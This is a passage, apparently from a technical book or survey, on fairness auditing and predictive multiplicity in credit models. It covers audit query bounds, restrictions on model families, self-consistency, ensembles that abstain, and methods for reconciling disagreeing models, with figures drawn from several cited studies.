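A regulator may worry only about a gap that grows. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, derive a lower bound on how much it could grow after B queries if the family can fit any labels. Suppose the lender approves 60% of all 5,000 men and 50% of all 5,000 women. The gap would widen if any of the 2,000 refused men got a loan or any of the 2,500 approved women lost hers. Call the number of these people N, here 4,500. The possible increase is at least

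(N − B) / (size of the larger group) = (4,500 − 1,000) / 5,000 = 70 points.

This raises the gap from 10 points to 80, even if all 1,000 queries happen to fall on those 4,500 people. A representative sample includes only 450 of them and leaves a possible gap of 91 points. The diameter is 1.8 in both cases, so choosing different people shifts the range without narrowing it. The regulator also could not plan the better sample in advance, because no answer in such a family helps predict another. A sample of only refused men and approved women would give a badly misleading estimate of the current gap.

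Verma and colleagues found much less room for change in real families of logistic regressions and small neural networks. On COMPAS, logistic regression had very little room for change left after about 50 queries.

Requiring accuracy would limit the change for any family, because two models that are each wrong about at most 5% of these applicants disagree about at most 10% of them. Yan and Zhang prove that if two models disagree about a share α of people, their gaps differ by at most α/p, which is 20 points here. But the regulator could not easily verify a replacement's accuracy, since outcomes are usually missing for refused applicants.

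### Prior knowledge and model updates

So far, we have assumed that the auditor sees the same decisions as ordinary applicants. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, drop that assumption and ask whether the auditor's knowledge of the task can compensate. They represent this knowledge as the set of models the auditor would find plausible, and assume that at least one of them has no gap. If the audited company also knows this set, the auditor's knowledge adds no assurance, because the company can always give answers that are plausible and show no gap.

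The auditor can keep some labelled examples private, compare the system's answers with the labels, and treat too many errors as a warning. This fails if the labels themselves show no gap, since answers without a gap may then match them well. How strict the auditor can be depends on how accurate honest models are.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this with up to 5,000 queries on photographs of celebrities and American census records. When the task was recognising smiles, the disparity that could escape detection shrank to zero as queries increased. Good models make few errors on this easy task, so the auditor can set a strict limit. In the other three cases, one with photographs and two predicting employment, some disparity could still go undetected. The researchers conclude that one-time audits are inherently limited and call for continuous or adaptive ones.

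A guarantee that covers every later model can also restrict the lender too much. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that the queries in Yan and Zhang's approach largely determine the model itself, which leaves little room for legitimate updates. They propose that the lender declare the class of models it may switch to. The auditor then looks for one, or all, of the models in that class with the same gap as the current model.

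The number of labelled examples needed to find one such member grows with a measure they call the SP dimension, named after statistical parity, or equal approval rates. This measure reflects only differences between labellings that affect how the groups compare, and it never exceeds the VC dimension. They also prove that no finite number of examples is enough if a class has an infinite VC dimension, which would include nearest-neighbour classifiers with unrestricted records.

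Researchers tested replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled examples, the error in the estimated gap was about 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on Student Performance. They had to represent each model class by a finite sample of its models, so the tests do not establish that the method would find every acceptable replacement.

After an update, an auditor can also compare the old and new models on the same people. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated such comparisons for gaps in error rates, which can be measured only when outcomes are known. In one setting, they ran 2,000 audits of 20 update histories, with 1,250 observations in each reporting period. They found that an auditor's method for calculating the margin of error can change how often the interval contains the true change, and that audits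 with more conclusive results were not necessarily more reliable.

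## Restrictions that make comparison with other models informative

If the lender describes its family as "any neural network with 95% accuracy", then for each of its 100 validation applicants the family contains a rival model that gives a different decision, and a regulator with a few hundred queries can guarantee almost nothing about the approval gap. A tighter description can improve both results if it removes one of the premises of the existence argument, but some popular restrictions remove none of them.

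### Limits on capacity

A limit on capacity means the family can no longer fit every possible set of labels. Suppose the 100 applicants are ranked by income, with 1 the lowest, and the lender may use only an income cut-off. Applicants 1 to 50 defaulted, except 10 and 20, and applicants 51 to 100 repaid, except 80 and 90. A cut-off between applicants 50 and 51 makes four errors. Moving it past one person in either direction makes five, and moving it further makes more. Only three cut-offs therefore reach 95% accuracy, and their predictions differ for only two people, so ambiguity falls from 100% to 2%.

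The drawback is that no acceptable cut-off gets the four exceptions right, even if their files contain a good explanation. Low capacity doesn't guarantee agreement either, since the small decision trees that Frohnapfel and colleagues listed in full had an ambiguity of 52%.

The right limit depends on the type of model. Besides the limits on tree depth and leaf size discussed earlier, Sokol and colleagues suggest counting the non-zero weights of a linear model, or using regularisation. Regularisation adds a penalty for complexity to the training error, so each exception a model fits increases the penalty. One form, LASSO, penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many weights to zero.

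In a network, penalties on the weights favour scores that change gradually. The term that singled out Ben rose by 5 points over a distance of 0.05, a slope of 100. Suppose the lender allows a slope of at most 10 and also requires every applicant's score to be at least 1 point from the threshold. A network that approves Ben gives him at least 1, so anyone within 0.2 of his file scores above −1 and must be approved too, because no score can fall between −1 and 1. Both limits are necessary, because under the slope limit alone a gentle bump could lift Ben just above the threshold and approve only him. With 20 features, few people are within 0.2 of anyone, so this restriction has the most effect where files lie close together.

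A penalty excludes no models from the family if the lender uses it in training but leaves it out of the family's description. Ben can then add his 41 units after training, and the resulting model still matches the description.

### Monotone and interpretable models

Sokol and colleagues prefer restrictions that follow from the subject matter, and give monotonicity as an example. The rule mentioned earlier, that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, is a monotonicity restriction.

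If income is the only feature, the monotone rules are exactly the income cut-offs. Each added feature weakens the restriction, because monotonicity constrains a pair of applicants only if one is at least as good as the other on every feature. With d independent features, a random pair meets this condition with probability 2 / 2ᵈ, which is 25% for three features and one in 524,288 for 20. Among 100 applicants with 20 independent features, there would almost certainly be no such pair, so monotonicity would exclude none of the 75 million labellings with five errors. Real features are correlated, so more pairs meet the condition, but a lender should count them before relying on monotonicity.

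Limiting the form of the model makes the comparison more informative. Suppose the lender uses a scorecard with five yes-or-no questions, gives 0 to 3 points for each "yes", and approves anyone whose total reaches a threshold set between 1 and 15. There are 4⁵ × 15 = 15,360 such scorecards. Applicants fall into at most 32 groups based on their answers, and everyone in a group gets the same decision, so a scorecard can single out an applicant only if nobody else gave the same answers.

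A rival scorecard is also easy to read. If it approves Ben because it gives three points for a clean record where the lender's gives two, the two sides can argue about how many points a clean record should earn. Sokol and colleagues consider this kind of restriction particularly promising, since high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models anyway. Singh and Castillo's scoring models for prisoners, which used no negative points, still gave conflicting predictions for about 30% of people.

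### More validation data and further metrics

More validation data narrows the equal-performance set if something else already limits the family. In the earlier example, chance moved the measured accuracy of equally good networks by about 2.2 percentage points on a list of 100, but by 0.2 points on a list of 10,000. The longer list therefore allows a tolerance tight enough to exclude networks that are actually less accurate. More data doesn't help in a fully flexible family. At 95% accuracy, a list of 10,000 allows 500 errors, and for any given person the family still includes a model that reaches this accuracy and gets that person wrong.

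Adding more metrics has the same weakness. Sokol and colleagues mention comparing models by accuracy first and then by precision and recall, but they call the choice of metrics a stopgap when nothing in the subject matter supports it. Even if the lender divides its applicants into five age bands of 20 people and demands exactly one error in each, the number of possible labellings falls only from 75 million to 20⁵ = 3.2 million, and for every applicant some permitted labelling still gives the opposite prediction.

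### Fairness corrections that increased disagreement

Some added requirements make individual predictions more arbitrary. In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, then applied standard corrections to bring the error rates of two groups closer together. On a task about student performance, the random forests mostly agreed before the correction. Afterward, they still agreed about roughly half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip.

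On Brazilian college entrance exams, corrections cut the average gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But two of the three methods also made scores vary much more between seeds for about half of the people. The third produced models that agreed on about 90% of people, so the harm depends on the method.

A fairness requirement can add disagreement, even though removing models from a fixed set can never raise its ambiguity. Long and colleagues explain this with classifiers that apply a threshold to one feature. Without the requirement, a single threshold is the most accurate. It violates the requirement, and the two best thresholds that satisfy the requirement are equally accurate and lie on either side of the original. The requirement thus removes the unique best model and moves the comparison to a lower accuracy, where two models tie.

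Perfect equality between groups is also compatible with full ambiguity. Ten models of the lender's 50 men and 50 women could each be wrong about a different five men and five women. All ten would be 90% accurate for both groups, and every applicant would get a wrong prediction from one of them.

Long and colleagues recommend averaging the corrected models' scores. On the exam data, averages of 30 models varied about as little as single uncorrected forests, and on a second education data set, 17 models were enough. The averages stayed close to equal error rates in these tests, but they are not guaranteed to do so. Later work also raises the question of how often such corrections are needed.

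### Self-consistency

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure how often models disagree about a person, which avoids the question of whether any rival exists. Self-consistency is the probability that two models from the same training process, trained on different samples of the data, give the person the same prediction:

SC(x) = P( f(x) = g(x) ).

To estimate it, they draw B new training sets from the original one with replacement and train a model on each. If B₁ models approve the person and B₀ refuse, the estimate is

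1 − 2 · B₀ · B₁ / (B · (B − 1)).

If 30 of 100 models approve Ben, his self-consistency is about 58%. If one approves him, it is 98%. An even split gives the minimum, about 50%.

Self-consistency is informative even when ambiguity is 100%. Two of the 75 million labellings, drawn at random, agree about any applicant 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). That figure is the same for everyone because all errors are equally likely in the draw. Ordinary training makes some errors more likely than others, so self-consistency can differ between Ana and Ben, and a network that somebody built around one applicant's file doesn't affect it. However, self-consistency doesn't measure accuracy, so models that always make the same mistake about someone are perfectly self-consistent.

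Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on each of ten divisions of the data. On COMPAS, about half the people had a self-consistency below 70%, and nearly a quarter had a self-consistency of about 50%. On Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 90%, but predictions for men were less consistent than predictions for women.

### Averaging and abstaining

For most people, a majority vote makes the decision depend much less on chance. If 30% of the networks the lender could train would approve Ben, a vote of 101 of them would approve him less than once in 10,000 tries. If the networks split evenly on someone, the vote still has a 50% chance of approving them.

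Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble abstain when self-consistency is below a chosen level. At a level of 75%, an ensemble of 101 models decides a case only if at most 14 of them disagree with the majority. The researchers also tried a version in which each of the 101 members is itself a majority vote of many models. These members agree more often, so the ensemble abstains less. The table shows both versions for random forests on the Adult dataset.

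| | One forest | 101 forests | 101 voters, each a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on people it decides | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| No decision, women | none | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| No decision, men | none | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Gap between men and women in missed high incomes | 6.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |

Much of the first version's accuracy comes from leaving hard cases undecided. The forests would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the people it set aside. As with the medical ensembles that had to be unanimous, somebody else has to decide those cases. On COMPAS, the first version would leave almost half of the cases undecided, equivalent to about 50 of the lender's 100 applicants.

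Cooper and colleagues also found that error rates were close to equal between groups on all but two of their tasks before any fairness correction. Adult was one of the exceptions. They attribute earlier reports of large gaps to testing too few models, since group error rates vary widely by chance from model to model. Abstention explains part of the result, because the published gaps cover only people for whom the ensemble makes a prediction. But on COMPAS, the average single forest already had an error gap of only about one percentage point between white and non-white defendants. A developer should therefore measure the gap over many retrained models before applying a correction that increases disagreement among them. Equal error rates don't settle a disparate impact claim, though, since that depends on selection rates.

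### Sending contested cases to people

The proposal by Frohnapfel and colleagues for the EU's AI Act also relies on abstention. The Act's annex on technical documentation requires "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons" but doesn't explain how to choose those persons, and no one can measure accuracy for a person whose outcome happens once. The proposal therefore has providers report conflict between models instead. If a provider supplies the lender with 20 alternative models and six of them approve Ben, his conflict ratio is 0.3, and a loan officer should examine his application.

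They acknowledge that this requires more of the organisations using a system than the Act does. The legal basis for the provider's part is also open to dispute. A separate duty to tell users about performance for specific persons applies only "when appropriate", and the Act leaves the choice of metrics largely to technical standards. A low conflict ratio also doesn't show that a prediction is accurate.

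The wide accuracy tolerance is a bigger practical problem. In the main experiments, a model counted as comparably good if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best. On census data about employment, where the best tree was 78% accurate, a model with 68% accuracy qualified. A careful developer would reject that model, so its disagreement is weak evidence that a decision was arbitrary. The proposal works better with the narrower tolerances that other researchers use.

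*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, from September 2026, adds a second signal to the ensemble's margin (the distance of its average score from the threshold) to help decide which cases to send to an expert. This signal is how much each member's score changes after a small perturbation to the model's internal representation of the case. If two applicants both have an average score of 70%, but small perturbations move one applicant's scores between 40% and 90%, that application should go to a loan officer.

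The paper tests this on language models adapted to text and tabular tasks. Ensembles let far fewer wrong predictions through unreviewed than checking a single model did, and sent moderately more cases to experts. Fairly small ensembles behaved much like the whole set of equally performing models, though they typically sent fewer correct predictions to experts and missed more errors. The measure can still miss a mistake that all the models make with high confidence.

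### Repairing disagreements between models

Averaging leaves the individual models as they were. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use disagreements to improve them. Their method compares two models that predict probabilities, using data that neither model has seen:

1. Find the people for whom the two predictions differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than a share α of the population.
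2. Divide them into those to whom the first model gives the higher probability and those to whom the second does.
3. In each group, compare both models' average predictions with the actual rate. Choose the group and model with the largest error, weighted by group size.
4. Shift that model's predictions for the group by the size of the error, then return to the first step.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 new records, and for 250 of these borrowers network A's prediction is at least 20 points above network B's. On average, A gives them a 70% chance of repaying and B gives them 45%. Of the 250, 150 repaid, or 60%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. A's average prediction was therefore about 10 points too high, and B's was about 15 points too low. Raising B's predictions for this group by 15 points lowers its average squared error over all 1,000 records by 0.25 × 0.15², or about 0.0056.

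If two models' average predictions for the same group differ by ε, at least one average must be wrong by ε/2 or more. Each correction of such an error reduces squared error by at least a fixed amount, and squared error can't fall below zero, so the process soon ends. Roth and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate models can disagree substantially about many people only if someone chooses not to improve them.

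The number of records that guarantees success grows with 1 / (α³ε²), compared with 1 / (αε²) for estimating the rate in one group that makes up a share α of the population. Agreement on 99% of people therefore takes roughly 10,000 times as many records as that single estimate. This guarantee doesn't require more records for more complex models, which is an advantage with neural networks.

The method cannot settle a disagreement about one person in this way. Suppose the networks agree about everyone except Ben, to whom A gives 70% and B gives 30%. His loan will have only one outcome, and either outcome is compatible with both predictions. The process stops at the first step because one person is less than the share α. Roth and colleagues discuss the same case, calling the person Kasey. They can promise only that few people are in this position, which makes it feasible for an institution to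 consult experts about them or give them the more favourable prediction.

Two models can predict nearly the same probability for a person and still lead to opposite decisions, as when one predicts 49%, the other predicts 51%, and the decision threshold is 50%. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that also makes the models agree on the best action for each person.

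Roth and colleagues blame multiplicity on restricting models to one class. This seems to contradict the case for a narrower family, but reconciliation deals with disagreement about many people, while a narrow family can prevent a model from singling out one person. The two approaches do conflict in practice, because reconciliation may change a model so that it no longer belongs to its original class. For example, suppose a correction raises the predictions for a group, and someone with a slightly higher income falls just outside it. The corrected network may refuse that person while approving a poorer person in the group, which breaks the monotonicity rule.

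The method also suggests a better way for Ben to challenge the lender. Roth and colleagues propose that a model's owner keep a separate sample for challenges. Anyone may name a group for which the predictions are wrong on average, and the owner must correct the model if the group is large enough and the error substantial. Ben would have to show that the lender underestimates people like him. This is harder than building a network that approves him, but it gives a much better reason to change the decision.

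*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) adapted the idea to collections of 25 models of several types. The method starts with the pair that disagrees most and moves the less accurate model's predictions partly towards the recorded outcomes and partly towards the original average of all 25. It keeps a change only if squared error on validation data falls. The table shows percentage changes relative to the unrepaired collection, except for accuracy, where the change is relative to that collection's average prediction. Two models disagree here if their probabilities differ by more than five percentage points.

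| Data set | Frequency of disagreement | Average range of predictions per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −99.7% | −84.6% | +0.3% |
| COMPAS | −99.8% | −89.6% | −0.7% |
| Census, mobility | −90.5% | −69.7% | +1.0% |
| Census, travel time | −96.1% | −76.9% | +2.6% |

Disagreement among the 25 models nearly vanished, with little or no loss of accuracy. But some of that agreement is built into the method, which pulls the models towards their common average. The repair also applies only to these 25 models, and a new one may disagree with all of them. It does not correct errors that the 25 models share.

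To correct errors that the models share, Haghighat and colleagues adjust each model's prediction to fit the outcomes of similar people in the validation data. Used alone, this lowered accuracy on all four data sets, by up to 4.2%, perhaps because each adjustment used only five similar people. A third technique changes training labels that the models, on average, strongly contradict. In the lender's data, it could relabel a borrower who repaid as a defaulter because the models had predicted default. This removes evidence that the models were wrong, and used alone it didn't consistently reduce disagreement.

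### Justifying the restriction

A refused applicant can object that the lender has only moved its arbitrary choice from the model to the family. Suppose every accurate tree with six levels approves Ben and every accurate tree with seven refuses him. A lender that specifies seven levels will find no disagreement about his case. A family containing only the network that seed 17 produces has an ambiguity of zero, even though there is no reason to prefer that seed, so low ambiguity is not evidence that a restriction was reasonable.

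The best reply is that the lender can give a public, subject-matter reason for a restriction before it knows anyone's result. Sokol and colleagues ask for restrictions that fit both the social context and the process that generated the data. Monotonicity in income qualifies, because a borrower with more income has more to repay with. People who know about lending can dispute that reason, and the rule applies to everyone. If the lender publishes the rule before any applications arrive, it can't have chosen it to refuse Ben. The lender could also announce seed 17 in advance, but it would have no subject-matter reason for that choice. Courts would face a similar question about single models under Laufer and colleagues' "reasonably projected" standard.

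The reply doesn't cover every choice, since lending gives no reason to prefer seven levels to six, or a self-consistency of 75% to 80%. For such settings, the lender could try several defensible values and treat an application as contested if the decision depends on which one it uses. Announcing a rule early also protects individuals better than groups. A lender may not know who will apply next month, but it can know from old records that a restriction will widen the gap between men and women, so it still has to look for less discriminatory alternatives.

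A public reason can also turn out to be wrong. If new records show that, among otherwise similar applicants, those with very high incomes default more often, the lender should drop the monotonicity rule. By then it knows whom the change will help and hurt, so it can no longer tell a refused applicant that it chose the rule in advance.
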